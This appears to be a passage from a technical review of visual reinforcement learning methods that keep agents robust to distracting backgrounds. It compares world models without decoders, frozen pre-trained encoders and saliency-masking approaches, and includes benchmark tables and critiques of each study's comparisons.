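MInCo's mean return was 850 in plain scenes, only about 30 points higher than with video backgrounds. Its reward, dynamics and action losses are the more likely reasons it ignores the videos. Its image loss probably is not, because both shifted copies contain the same video frame and an encoder can match them by recording that frame. Keeping β constant lowered the returns considerably, but removing the action loss made only a small difference.

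HRSSM, the method in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, also avoids reconstructing pixels. It hides blocks of the image sequence from one copy of the model and trains that copy to match the representations of another copy that receives the full sequence. It also adds a bisimulation loss. Freed and colleagues point out that neither part is enough alone, because the masks can hide details the task needs and the bisimulation loss depends on an imperfect dynamics model.

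### Keeping only what the actions influence

An agent's actions move its own body but not the video behind it. Inverse dynamics uses this difference by training a network g to recover the action from two successive representations:

‖ g(φ(x_t), φ(x_{t+1})) − a_t ‖²

The video frame does not help recover the torque on the walker's knee, so this loss does not train the encoder to represent the video, even if its frames are perfectly predictable.

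The same reasoning applies to a goal that the agent cannot move. In reacher-easy, suppose two images show the arm in the same position, with the target on the left in one and on the right in the other. The change in the arm's angle between consecutive images is enough to determine the torque, wherever the target is. An encoder can therefore reach the lowest possible loss while giving the left-target and right-target images the same vector. The policy would then have to choose the same action for both targets, although they require opposite movements.

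In StarWM's experiments, inverse dynamics gives the attention module no signal about the target, so only the contrastive loss can make the module attend to it. When the background showed random video frames, the target was the only thing outside the arm that stayed constant during an episode, and the module learned to attend to it through the contrastive loss. When the video played in order, attending to the video could reduce the loss instead. One fix is StarWM-R, a variant that also trains the attention module to predict the reward.

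| Task and background | StarWM | StarWM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, random frames | 690 | 657 |
| Reacher, video in order | 391 | 789 |
| Ball-in-cup-catch, random frames | 98 | 303 |
| Ball-in-cup-catch, video in order | 114 | 304 |

StarWM's world model already predicted the reward in both variants. This did not preserve information about the target, because a world model cannot recover information that the attention module fails to pass on. In ball-in-cup-catch, the ball moves passively on a string, so single actions explain little of its motion. Reward prediction tripled the return to 304, still far below the 948 that StarWM earned against a plain background.

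*Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Chen and Liu, 2023) introduces SAR, which trains a SAC agent's encoder so that a second network can predict the next several actions from the current representation and the rewards that follow. The network predicts the cosine and sine of random combinations of these actions, whereas CRESP does this for rewards. SAR gets the actions to predict by running the current policy on the stored images, because older actions reflect a worse policy.

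Unlike an inverse dynamics model, SAR's predictor is not given the next image, so it cannot infer the torque from the arm's movement. It needs information about the target to predict where a competent policy will move the arm. SAR scored 795 on reacher-easy in the original tests, compared with CRESP's 672. But if the policy still reacts to the background video, the video also helps to predict its actions, and the loss then encourages the encoder to keep information about the video.

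The original tests changed only the background, with two training videos and 30 unseen test videos. When Freed and colleagues changed the background, colours and camera together, SAR scored 108 on reacher-easy. SAR's original results therefore do not extend to the harder setting, although the two studies also used different training videos, and Liang and colleagues report each run's best score. SAR relies on the distractor's movements being unrelated to those of the task. A moving camera violates this condition in the image because it shifts the arm and the scenery together.

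### The VIBES objective

VIBES, the 2026 method of Freed and colleagues, replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss with a test of whether z_t is sufficient. It trains the encoder and world model to maximise the sum over time of

log p(r_t | z_t, a_t) + log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log p_adv(z_t | full history)

The first term measures reward sufficiency, which is high when the latent vector and the action are enough to predict the reward. The other two measure dynamics sufficiency by comparing two predictions of the next latent vector. The dynamics model predicts it from only the previous latent vector and action, while an additional network, the adversary, uses all the earlier images, actions and latent vectors.

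Suppose the encoder records the walker's pose but not its speed. The dynamics model cannot predict how far the legs will move, but the adversary can, using earlier images. If the adversary's log-probability for the next vector is 5 and the dynamics model's is 3, the objective falls by 2. If the encoder also records the speed, the dynamics model can predict the next vector as well as the adversary does, which removes the penalty.

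The encoder could also close the gap by discarding the pose, since neither network would then have anything to predict. Reward prediction protects VIBES from this collapse because the walker's reward depends on its pose, so discarding the pose lowers the reward term.

Training alternates between updating the encoder and world model with the adversary's weights frozen and updating the adversary to improve its predictions. The adversary learns faster than the encoder so that it stays close to optimal. If it is exactly optimal, a small change in its weights does not affect its prediction score to first order, so freezing them gives the correct gradient. VIBES then trains its actor and critic in imagination, much as Dreamer does.

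The objective does not penalise keeping a distractor. If z_t records a random background, the adversary cannot predict it better than the dynamics model can, so the gap stays at zero. RePo penalises such a background, whereas VIBES relies on a bottleneck. The encoder outputs 50 numbers, scaled so that the vector has length 1, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. The noise obscures small differences, so the vector can carry only limited information, and the encoder should use it for what predicts the reward.

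This limit is not especially tight. By a standard formula for noisy channels, such a vector can carry at most 25 × log₂(201), or about 191 bits. Identifying one frame among the few hundred in four short training videos takes only 8 or 9 bits. The bottleneck encourages the encoder to drop the video when precise information about the body competes for the same capacity, but does not force it to.

### What the theorems do not prove

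The main theorem states that the objective equals

C − Δ − M

where C is a constant. Δ is the information that the full history holds about the next latent vector and the reward beyond what the current latent vector and action provide. M measures the errors of the dynamics and reward models. If those models are accurate, maximising the objective is the same as minimising Δ. A second theorem states that if Δ and M can both reach zero, and the training data cover all histories and actions, every best solution groups histories into a valid bisimulation.

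The second theorem does not apply to the encoder that Freed and colleagues use. Their encoder adds Gaussian noise, so any latent vector could, with some tiny probability, have come from any history. They prove that the vector can then be exactly sufficient for the reward only if the reward does not depend on the history. The smallest possible Δ may still be tiny, because vectors that are far apart are rarely confused when the noise is added.

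The evidence that VIBES discards distractors comes from experiments. Neither theorem proves that it does, because an encoder that kept every detail would also form a valid bisimulation, and the theory does not cover the bottleneck.

Freed and colleagues also cannot estimate Δ directly and do not convert it into a bound on lost return. Both theorems assume an optimal adversary, but the trained adversary only approximates one, and the training code keeps the dynamics term from becoming positive when the adversary lags behind. On cheetah-run, the adversary's advantage over the dynamics model shrank about 15-fold during training but never reached zero.

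### VIBES on the Distracting Control Suite

Freed and colleagues trained VIBES for 500,000 steps on each of six tasks, with all three kinds of distractor at the easy setting, and tested it with unseen videos. The last column of the table matters because they copied some rows from earlier papers instead of running those methods themselves.

| Method | Mean of six tasks | Reacher-easy | Mean of the other five | Source of the scores |
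|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 655 | Freed and colleagues |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 599 | Freed and colleagues |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 635 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| CURL | 391 | 253 | 419 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 343 | 428 | 326 | Stone and colleagues |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 266 | Freed and colleagues |
| SAR | 173 | 108 | 185 | Freed and colleagues |
| DBC | 68 | 89 | 64 | Freed and colleagues |

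VIBES has a significantly higher mean than every other method in the table. Much of the lead comes from reacher-easy. Without that task, VIBES would be only 20 points ahead of CoRe, the contrastive world-model agent from 2021. VIBES differs significantly from HRSSM, the closest competitor that Freed and colleagues ran themselves, only on reacher-easy. Both CoRe (744) and CURL (678) scored significantly higher than VIBES (574) on walker-walk.

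Freed and colleagues suggest that other methods neglect the target in reacher-easy because the arm's actions do not affect it, whereas VIBES must keep whatever predicts the reward. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DreamerV3 also predicts the reward and scored only 332. DreamerV3 must also reconstruct thousands of pixels, which reduces the reward's influence on the representation.

Two ablations, each changing one part of VIBES, help to separate these causes. One removes the adversary, so the dynamics model just learns to predict the next latent vector. The other keeps the architecture but brings back reconstruction in place of the adversary. Each entry is a mean over five seeds.

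| Task | VIBES | No adversary | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-cup-catch | 844 | 593 | 144 |
| Cartpole-swingup | 696 | 658 | 543 |
| Cheetah-run | 489 | 436 | 469 |
| Finger-spin | 670 | 469 | 347 |
| Reacher-easy | 930 | 925 | 360 |
| Walker-walk | 574 | 556 | 639 |
| Mean | 701 | 606 | 417 |

Without the adversary, VIBES is self-prediction with reward prediction and a bottleneck, and it still scored 189 points more than the version with reconstruction. Adding the adversary raised the score by another 95 points. The adversary made almost no difference on reacher-easy, so the success there comes from predicting rewards and latent vectors without reconstructing the image.

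The adversary helped most on ball-in-cup-catch. Freed and colleagues prove that its term becomes a constant when the dynamics are deterministic and the images fully reveal the state. The simulator is deterministic, but a moving background or camera can hide part of the scene, which would make the adversary useful. The small ball in this task would be easy to hide, which fits this explanation, but the experiments do not test it directly.

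Reconstruction did about as well as VIBES on cheetah-run and had a higher mean on walker-walk, though neither difference is significant. The walker and the cheetah take up more of the image than a ball or a target, so reconstructing the image may preserve more of the information the policy needs, but Freed and colleagues leave this question open.

The version of VIBES with reconstruction also scored 140 points more than DreamerV3. Both reconstruct the image, so this difference must come from other parts of the agent, such as the bottleneck or the encoder's separate memory. Comparing VIBES directly with DreamerV3 therefore overstates the effect of removing reconstruction.

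### A large Dreamer in front of real rooms

Reconstruction did much better in Realistic ManiSkill, where a robot arm works in front of photographed rooms. Freed and colleagues compared VIBES with two sizes of DreamerV3, using six seeds each. They took the scores for TIA, Denoised MDP, RePo and HRSSM from the HRSSM paper.

| Method | Learned parameters | Lift cube | Turn faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
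| DreamerV3-12M | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without adversary | 1.4 million | 509 | 365 |
| DreamerV3-1M | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 284 | 278 |
| TIA | 13.8 million | 274 | 47 |
| Denoised MDP | 7.5 million | 155 | 71 |
| RePo | 1.7 million | 83 | 92 |

The larger DreamerV3 had the highest mean on both tasks, but its lead over VIBES is not statistically significant (p = 0.25 for lifting the cube and 0.11 for turning the faucet). Six seeds are too few to conclude that the two are equally good. DreamerV3 also collected 203,000 steps of experience and VIBES only 100,000, though both had about 100,000 training updates.

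The room stays still during each episode, so the model has to identify it only once and can then remember it, which is much easier than following a video. The results also fit the argument that a model with enough capacity can store both the background and the task, because the small DreamerV3 scored 105 on the faucet task and the large one scored 851.

VIBES was less reliable without its adversary, failing to learn the faucet task in two of six runs. The adversary contains more than half of VIBES's parameters, but the agent does not need it after training.

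Because VIBES discards everything irrelevant to one reward, it has to learn a new representation if the task changes from lifting the cube to arranging the furniture behind it. A model that reconstructs the whole scene may already contain the information needed for the new task.

### Other decoder-free models of 2026

R2-Dreamer, which Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, introduced, keeps DreamerV3's design but removes the decoder and uses no augmentation. A linear layer maps z_t to a vector k_t, and the loss compares k_t with the encoder's output e_t for the same image. Let C_ij be the correlation, across a batch, between coordinate i of k_t and coordinate j of e_t. The loss is

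Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + α Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

The first sum trains the latent vector to match the encoder's output. The second discourages different coordinates from carrying the same information, which helps prevent collapse.

R2-Dreamer was competitive with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on 20 plain DeepMind Control tasks. It trained on walker-walk in 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for Dreamer in the same code. Its advantage was clearest when Morihira and colleagues shrank the objects that matter to the task, for example reducing the target in reacher to a third of its size. Adding random shifts made the agent worse on these tasks, perhaps because shifts distort details only a few pixels wide.

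Morihira and colleagues suggested that R2-Dreamer might also resist moving backgrounds, but did not test this. Zhang and colleagues did so in their StarWM study. The table averages their returns over six DeepMind Control tasks, with three seeds per task. The agents trained for three million steps with videos playing in order and one million with the frames in random order.

| Method | Redraws the image | Video in order | Random frames |
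|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | No | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM-R | Yes, in two parts | 538 | 542 |
| StarWM | Yes, in two parts | 437 | 472 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 165 | 247 |
| Denoised MDP | Yes | 96 | 109 |
| Iso-Dream++ | Yes | 55 | 105 |

DreamerV3 averaged 826 on the same tasks with plain backgrounds. R2-Dreamer handled ordinary videos best but did worse than DreamerV3 when the frames came in random order. This is probably because R2-Dreamer's loss trains z_t to match the encoder's output, which can contain the background. When the next frame is predictable, z_t can include it without a large KL penalty, but matching random frames requires new information at every step, which the KL term penalizes.

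R2-Dreamer may therefore have earned its score with ordinary background videos by learning to predict them, rather than by having an encoder that ignores them. A world model can also handle distracting backgrounds without removing the decoder. StarWM-R reconstructs every image and was the most consistent method across both kinds of background.

Another weakness of earlier decoder-free models was that they did worse than Dreamer in Crafter, a survival game with many objects and goals. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) closed that gap by training the model to predict continuous representations computed without random sampling. This shows that a world model can learn a visually varied task without reconstructing its images, but Crafter does not test robustness to irrelevant backgrounds.

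Removing the decoder does not protect an agent from distractors it did not see in training. TD-MPC2 has no decoder, yet it lost almost all of its performance when Park and colleagues tested it with video surroundings. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* points out that TD-MPC2 does not have to reconstruct irrelevant detail, but that its encoder still processes every corrupted pixel.

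## Encoders pre-trained on other images

TD-MPC2's encoder had been trained only on plain scenes before Park and colleagues tested it with video backgrounds. An alternative is to start with an encoder already trained on a large collection of other images, such as photographs or videos of people using their hands, and train only the policy on the task. Most experiments of this kind freeze the encoder's weights while the agent learns. Pre-training exposes the encoder to many backgrounds but never requires it to distinguish one walking pose from another, so it may be more stable than an encoder trained on the task, but less sufficient.

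### What freezing the encoder isolates

A new training loss changes the encoder, which changes the policy and therefore the images the agent collects, and those images change the encoder again. Freezing the encoder breaks this loop. Researchers can measure the encoder's properties before they train any agent, and training the agent cannot tune the encoder to the training scene. If two agents differ only in their frozen encoders and one transfers better, the difference in transfer must come from the encoders.

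Encoders differ in size and output format as well as in what they have learned. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) compared three encoders inside DreamerV3. The agent's usual convolutional encoder has 5.1 million parameters. DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on 142 million images, has 21 million, and CLIP, pre-trained on 400 million captioned images, has 88 million. For each image, DINOv2 outputs 256 vectors of 384 numbers, while CLIP outputs a single vector of 768. Comparing the encoders' raw representation deviations would mean little, because their outputs differ in size and scale.

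The layers after the encoder also affect robustness. Most agents pass the frozen output φ(x) through a trained linear layer W, so the policy receives Wφ(x), and a distractor f changes the policy's input by ‖W(φ(x) − φ(f(x)))‖. Training in a plain scene does not optimize W to suppress the directions in which unfamiliar backgrounds move the encoder's output.

### PIE-G

*Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) introduces PIE-G, which uses a frozen encoder in DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ that replaces SAC with an algorithm whose policy is deterministic. The encoder is ResNet18, a convolutional network pre-trained to classify the photographs in the ImageNet dataset. PIE-G takes the output of the second of ResNet18's four main groups of layers, flattens it and passes it through one trained layer to form the policy's input.

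PIE-G also changes how the network normalises its features. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each feature and divides the result by a standard deviation. A network normally fixes these statistics after training, but PIE-G continues to update them while the policy trains and recalculates them from the test images. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the plain scene, and a video raises its mean to 5. The old statistics would give the normalised feature an average of 3, and recalculating them brings it back to 0. The change improved scores on the hardest tests, but it also means the encoder adjusts to the test scene even though its weights are frozen.

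The table compares PIE-G with SVEA, the augmentation method that trains its critic on clean and altered images.

| Task | SVEA, video-easy | PIE-G, video-easy | SVEA, video-hard | PIE-G, video-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 782 | 587 | 393 | 401 |
| Walker-stand | 961 | 957 | 834 | 852 |
| Walker-walk | 819 | 871 | 377 | 600 |
| Ball-in-cup-catch | 871 | 922 | 403 | 786 |
| Cheetah-run | 249 | 287 | 105 | 154 |
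| Finger-spin | 808 | 837 | 335 | 762 |
| Mean | 748 | 744 | 408 | 593 |

PIE-G and SVEA did equally well on video-easy, but on video-hard PIE-G lost 20% of its mean return while SVEA lost 45%. PIE-G's encoder was trained on photographs rather than on the task, so it could not learn to rely on the floor and shadow that video-hard removes. Yuan and colleagues also found that changing the background altered PIE-G's feature maps less than SVEA's.

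The comparison does not isolate the effect of the pre-trained weights, because PIE-G and SVEA use different reinforcement learning algorithms and only PIE-G recalculates its normalisation at test time. PIE-G also trains its policy on strongly altered images, just as SVEA does with its critic, so some of its robustness may come from the policy. PIE-G's architecture alone does not explain how fast it learns, because a frozen ResNet18 with random weights learned less well in the training scene. Yuan and colleagues do not report how well that network transfers to new scenes. Methods without pre-training have since scored higher on video-hard, where T2RD averages 703 and SGQN 748 over the five tasks other than cheetah-run, compared with 680 for PIE-G.

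The choice of layer had a large effect. The next table shows returns with new colours when the policy used the output of each group of layers.

| Task | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 840 | 884 | 845 | 306 |
| Walker-stand | 953 | 964 | 957 | 625 |
| Cheetah-run | 366 | 369 | 294 | 111 |

Early layers respond to edges and corners and preserve their positions. The last group of layers summarises what the picture contains, which helps to classify a photograph but not to measure the angle of a knee. Agents using the later groups also learned more slowly in the training scene, so the drop probably comes from missing information rather than instability.

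The images used for pre-training also affected performance. On four video-hard tasks, the mean return was 592 with ImageNet, 564 with CLIP and 426 with Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower Ego4D score to the difference in viewpoint. They describe all three encoders as competitive with earlier methods, but in this comparison they use a walker-stand score of 441 for SVEA, whereas the score is 834 in their main results and in the original SVEA paper. With 834, SVEA averages 413 across the four tasks, so the Ego4D encoder has almost no advantage over it.

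### Predicting transfer from a simpler task

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, compared 240 encoders of similar design, which makes it easier to see which of their properties matter. A robot finger with three joints had to reach a cube or push it to a target. The encoders were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers (here, ten) from which a decoder can rebuild it. The researchers trained the encoders on simulated images with cubes in eight colours, then froze them and trained 11,520 policies on them with SAC, using only four of the colours.

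The tests had two levels of difficulty. In the easier tests, the cube had one of the four colours that the encoder had seen but the policy had not. In the harder tests, the colour was new to both.

Researchers can score an encoder before training any policy, using about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a policy to reach the cube. They train a small network to predict the cube's position, rotation and colour, as well as the joint angles, from the frozen representation. The score is the network's accuracy on images with new cube colours, excluding its colour predictions. The network can locate a cube of a new colour only if the encoder still records the cube's position and does so in the same way as before. The score therefore measures stability and sufficiency together.

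For the reaching task with colours new to the encoder, the rank correlation between this score and the policies' reward was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the encoders. Accuracy on familiar images and reward in the training scene were useful guides to transfer in the easier tests but not in the harder ones, so an encoder that does well on familiar images can still transfer badly.

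This correlation does not prove that the encoder's stability caused the better transfer, since some other property could affect both. But the policy cannot have influenced the score, because the encoder was fixed before the policy existed. The policies also received joint angles and velocities directly, so the encoder mainly had to supply information about the cube. Most of the correlation came from how well the small network predicted the cube's position and rotation.

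The same experiments show that the policy affects transfer even when the encoders stay the same. Träuble and colleagues repeated all the training with a penalty on the size of each policy's first-layer weights. This improved transfer at both levels of difficulty, but it lowered training reward slightly in the reaching task and more in pushing. It also raised the correlation in the harder reaching tests from 0.80 to 0.89.

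Many policies also transferred to a new object shape and to the real robot. When a sphere replaced the cube and its colour was also new to the encoder, almost 70% of the policies brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average. The researchers then chose 50 policies with high-scoring encoders and ran them on the real robot with green and blue cubes, without further training. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube.

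### Fifteen encoders for robot manipulation

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) tested whether encoders designed for robots transfer better than ordinary image encoders. They compared 15 frozen encoders on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. For each encoder and task, they trained policies from two camera angles with three random seeds, for a total of 900 policies. They then tested each policy under ten changes of lighting, texture or surrounding objects, for a total of 9,000 evaluations.

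These policies learned by imitation. Each one copied the actions in ten expert demonstrations and also received the robot's joint readings. Every policy for a task trained on the same demonstrations, so differences in training data don't affect the comparison between encoders. But the policies never learned a value function or corrected their own mistakes during training, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

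Four of the encoders, R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP, came from work on manipulation or control. R3M and VIP did better than standard encoders in the training scenes but lost this advantage when the scenes changed. The best of the four ranked seventh among the 15 encoders. One MVP version's success rate fell from 39.9% to 6.6%. A vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs did better than R3M and MVP, although R3M used over 4 million frames from Ego4D.

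Augmentation and network architecture may explain this better than the subject of the images. The encoders that transferred well were often trained with strong augmentation, such as colour changes and blurring, whereas MVP was trained with none. Vision transformers also did slightly better than convolutional networks. In three pairs with the same training method and data, the transformer transferred much better in two and about equally well in the third.

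Among the vision transformers, the best predictor of transfer was how well the encoder separated objects from their surroundings without being trained to do so. A transformer summarizes an image as a weighted combination of small patches, and the weights form an attention map. Burns and colleagues compared the last layer's map with hand-labelled outlines of objects using the Jaccard index, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the map covers 100 pixels, the object covers 120 and they share 80, the index is 80 / (100 + 120 − 80) = 0.57.

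The Jaccard index correlated strongly and positively with success in changed scenes, both in rank order and in a linear fit. The correlation also held when the researchers added up to nine unrelated objects to the scene. One plausible reason is that changing the patches behind the robot has little effect on the summary if those patches receive almost no weight. Among the transformers, neither ImageNet accuracy nor a preference for shape over texture predicted transfer well.

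However, the comparison tests the predictors on different sets of encoders. The Jaccard index was available for all ten transformers, but the tests of ImageNet accuracy and shape preference left out three, including both versions of MVP. Encoders that transfer badly widen the range of results and can make a correlation look stronger, so comparing all the predictors on the seven shared transformers would be fairer.

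Burns and colleagues also tested two encoders on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver under different lighting and in a new position. MoCo-v3, which has a high Jaccard index, succeeded in four of ten trials, and MVP succeeded in none. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time. MVP's policy failed to locate the screwdriver, whereas MoCo-v3's policy usually found it but often grasped it badly.

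### Experiments in which frozen encoders did worse

In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) found that small encoders trained from scratch with random-shift augmentation performed about as well in unchanged scenes as the frozen encoders MVP, R3M and PVR, which combines several layers of a network pre-trained on ImageNet. They tested 17 tasks, using imitation and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DrQ-v2. In imitation on walker-walk, the small encoder scored 792 and the best frozen one 788. Without random shifts, the small encoder scored only 699, so a comparison with a badly trained small encoder can make pre-training look more useful than it is.

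They then tested the policies with random colours and video-easy backgrounds. The table gives the imitation policies' mean returns on four DeepMind Control tasks, as percentages of the maximum.

| Encoder | Random colours | Video-easy |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, with colour changes in training | 53 | 33 |
| From scratch, with photograph overlays in training | 39 | 47 |
| Best of the three frozen encoders | 37 | 9 |

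The three frozen encoders that Hansen and colleagues tested scored far below PIE-G on the same kind of background. Their policies learned from 100 demonstrations, whereas PIE-G learned by reinforcement from 500,000 steps of experience, used an early layer and recalculated its normalisation. PIE-G's policy also benefited from strong augmentation, but Hansen and colleagues found that adding colour changes while training a policy on a frozen encoder had little effect. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against these three encoders, used in this way, than against pre-training in general.

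*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of recorded experience, with up to a million steps for each combination of task, distractor and skill level. It covers walking and running tasks with moving backgrounds and cameras, and mazes with varied textures. The simplest method, training the encoder and policy together by imitation, gave the best results overall. An encoder pre-trained by inverse dynamics matched it on the walking and running tasks. Policies using DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, were only moderately successful.

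To find out why, the researchers froze each encoder and trained separate networks to reconstruct the image and the robot's true state from its representation. The representations from imitation and inverse dynamics gave poor images but accurate states, so these encoders had discarded the background and kept the pose. DINO's representation contained enough information to redraw the scene but too little about the state, so it was neither stable nor sufficient for these tasks.

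DMC-VB is a difficult test for DINO. Ortiz and colleagues padded its 64-by-64-pixel images to the 224 by 224 pixels that DINO requires, so the scene filled only about 8% of the input. The test videos were new, but they came from the same computer-generated collection as the training videos, so the encoders trained on the task had already been exposed to this kind of distractor. DINO was the only encoder in the study pre-trained on images from outside the benchmark.

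Schneider, Krug and colleagues found a similar disadvantage in agents that learn world models. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they tested twelve frozen encoders in DreamerV3, and fewer in TD-MPC2, on up to ten tasks. The colours, sizes or arrangements of objects varied during training, and the researchers held back 20% of the variations for testing. On average, agents that learned their encoders from scratch did better than those with frozen encoders on both familiar and new variations. They also learned at least as quickly in most cases.

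Schneider and colleagues attribute the problem to poor reward prediction. In a pendulum task, agents with larger errors in predicted reward tended to perform worse (r = −0.66), while errors in predicted dynamics had little relation to performance (r = −0.22). Pre-training on photographs does not train an encoder to separate states that earn different rewards. High-reward and low-reward images were more mixed together in the frozen encoders' representations, which suggests that these representations lack sufficiency.

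DreamerV3's world model normally reconstructs the camera image, but in this study the version with a frozen encoder reconstructed the encoder's output instead. If that output left out the position of a small object, the reconstruction loss could not make the model recover it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar kinds of change

Jones and colleagues suspected that these tests favoured encoders trained on the task, because the agents had already experienced the same kind of change during training. They therefore trained DreamerV3 with less variety, then tested it after changing something that had stayed constant during training. In one task, a robot arm picked up objects from a table. The easy test used new objects and positions, and the hard test also changed the table from light wood to darker wood. In the other task, a car trained in mostly sunny weather had to drive in fog, rain or darkness.

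In the easy table test, the encoder trained from scratch still did best, which agrees with the 2024 study, but in the hard test its return fell below that of an agent acting at random. In the driving test, it lost 79% of its return in the milder conditions and 87% in the worst ones, while a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost only 6% and 33%. Pre-training did not make the agents learn faster, so it helped only when the scene changed in an unfamiliar way.

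Jones and colleagues also plotted the agents' latent vectors in two dimensions. The vectors for images from the training scene and the hard test formed separate clusters with the encoder trained from scratch, but largely overlapped with the frozen encoders. This overlap is consistent with the frozen encoders being more stable, although such plots distort distances and cannot replace a direct measurement.

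The next table compares the conditions in the five studies that set pre-trained encoders against encoders trained on the task.

| Study | Learning method in the robustness test | Variation the encoder trained on the task had seen | Change at test | Frozen encoders compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Reinforcement | Altered images of a plain scene | Videos | Equal on video-easy, better on video-hard |
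| Hansen and colleagues | Mainly imitation | Altered images of a plain scene | Colours and videos | Worse |
| Ortiz and colleagues | Mainly imitation | Similar distractors | New examples of them | Worse or equal |
| Schneider and colleagues | Reinforcement with a world model | 80% of the variations | The other 20% | Worse |
| Jones and colleagues | Reinforcement with a world model | One table texture, mostly clear weather | New texture, bad weather | Much better in the hard tests |

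Frozen pre-trained encoders did best when the test included changes that the encoder trained on the task had never seen. If the training scenes or augmented images already include the change, an encoder trained on the task can learn to ignore it and still keep the details that the policy needs. Pre-training is therefore more useful when the designer cannot predict what will change.

This explanation is incomplete, because Hansen and colleagues found that MVP and R3M were no more robust than a small encoder trained with random shifts alone, which had seen no new colours or backgrounds. A large collection of images is therefore not enough to make an encoder robust. Neither MVP nor R3M had trained with colour changes, and the results of Burns and colleagues also suggest that augmentation during pre-training is important.

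### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Fine-tuning continues to train a pre-trained encoder on the new task. This can help the encoder capture task details it was missing, but it can also make the encoder rely on features of the training scene if that scene is plain. In PIE-G, fine-tuning lowered the video-hard return from 600 to 455 on walker-walk and from 852 to 771 on walker-stand.

Fine-tuning can help in an unchanged scene if the agent also uses augmentation. Hansen and colleagues used imitation learning to fine-tune three encoders on tasks in which a robot hand manipulated objects. The table shows success rates as percentages.

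| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned without shifts | Fine-tuned with random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVR | 53 | 51 | 65 |
| R3M | 64 | 56 | 81 |
| MVP | 44 | 19 | 31 |

Fine-tuning with shifts helped the two convolutional encoders, PVR and R3M, but harmed MVP, a vision transformer. The researchers suggest that transformers are harder to optimise, but MVP's pre-training also differed, so architecture may not be the only reason. These scores measure how well the policies learned the tasks, not how well they transferred.

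As a compromise, Jones and colleagues fine-tuned only the last quarter of the encoder's layers. On the table task, more fine-tuning gave higher returns in the training scene, but the fully fine-tuned encoders failed when the table changed, while the partly fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder lost only 28% of its return. Partial fine-tuning gave the highest return in the hardest test for three of the four combinations of encoder and task, and the frozen encoder did best in the fourth. Each result is an average over only three seeds.

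The fully fine-tuned encoders had also lost much of what they had learned in pre-training. The encoders' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs fell as the amount of fine-tuning increased. Across the encoders, the correlation between this accuracy and return in the hardest tests was 0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the table task. The correlations between the Jaccard index and return were 0.80 and 0.81, respectively.

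These figures differ from those of Burns and colleagues, who found that ImageNet accuracy predicted little among frozen transformers. Burns and colleagues compared encoders with different pre-training, while Jones and colleagues compared versions of just two encoders, so accuracy in the Jones study mostly measures how much each version had forgotten. Forgetting does not fully explain transfer, because partial fine-tuning usually improved transfer even though it reduced both accuracy and the Jaccard index. The partly fine-tuned encoders also predicted rewards better than the frozen ones, so a gain in sufficiency may have outweighed a small loss of stability.

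## Cleaning the image or adapting the encoder at deployment

Fine-tuning an encoder on a task usually requires rewards, which a robot may be unable to measure once it is in use. Two approaches aim to give the policy familiar representations without new rewards. One removes the distractor from the image before it reaches the encoder. The other keeps training the encoder in the new scene with a reward-free loss.

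These repairs can also help locate the cause of a failure. Suppose a walker loses return when a video plays in the background, and a repair restores most of that return without changing the policy. The policy must still be able to control the walker, so the fault was in its input. This reasoning holds only if the policy was complete before the repair and stayed fixed afterwards, and most masking methods do not meet that condition.

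### Masks trained by the critic

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, derive a mask from the critic's own gradients. Their method, SGQN, calculates how strongly each pixel influences the estimated value and keeps only the most influential pixels, often the top 2% to 5%. The result is a mask M of ones and zeros. One loss trains the critic to give the same value when the other pixels are blacked out:

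( Q(φ(x), a) − Q(φ(x ⊙ M), a) )²

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A second loss trains the encoder so that another network can predict the original image's mask from a version of the image with a photograph overlaid. The table shows mean returns over five DeepMind Control tasks.

| Losses added to SAC | Plain scene | Video-easy | Video-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 543 | 321 | 126 |
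| Same value for the masked image | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| Predicting the mask | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| Both (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

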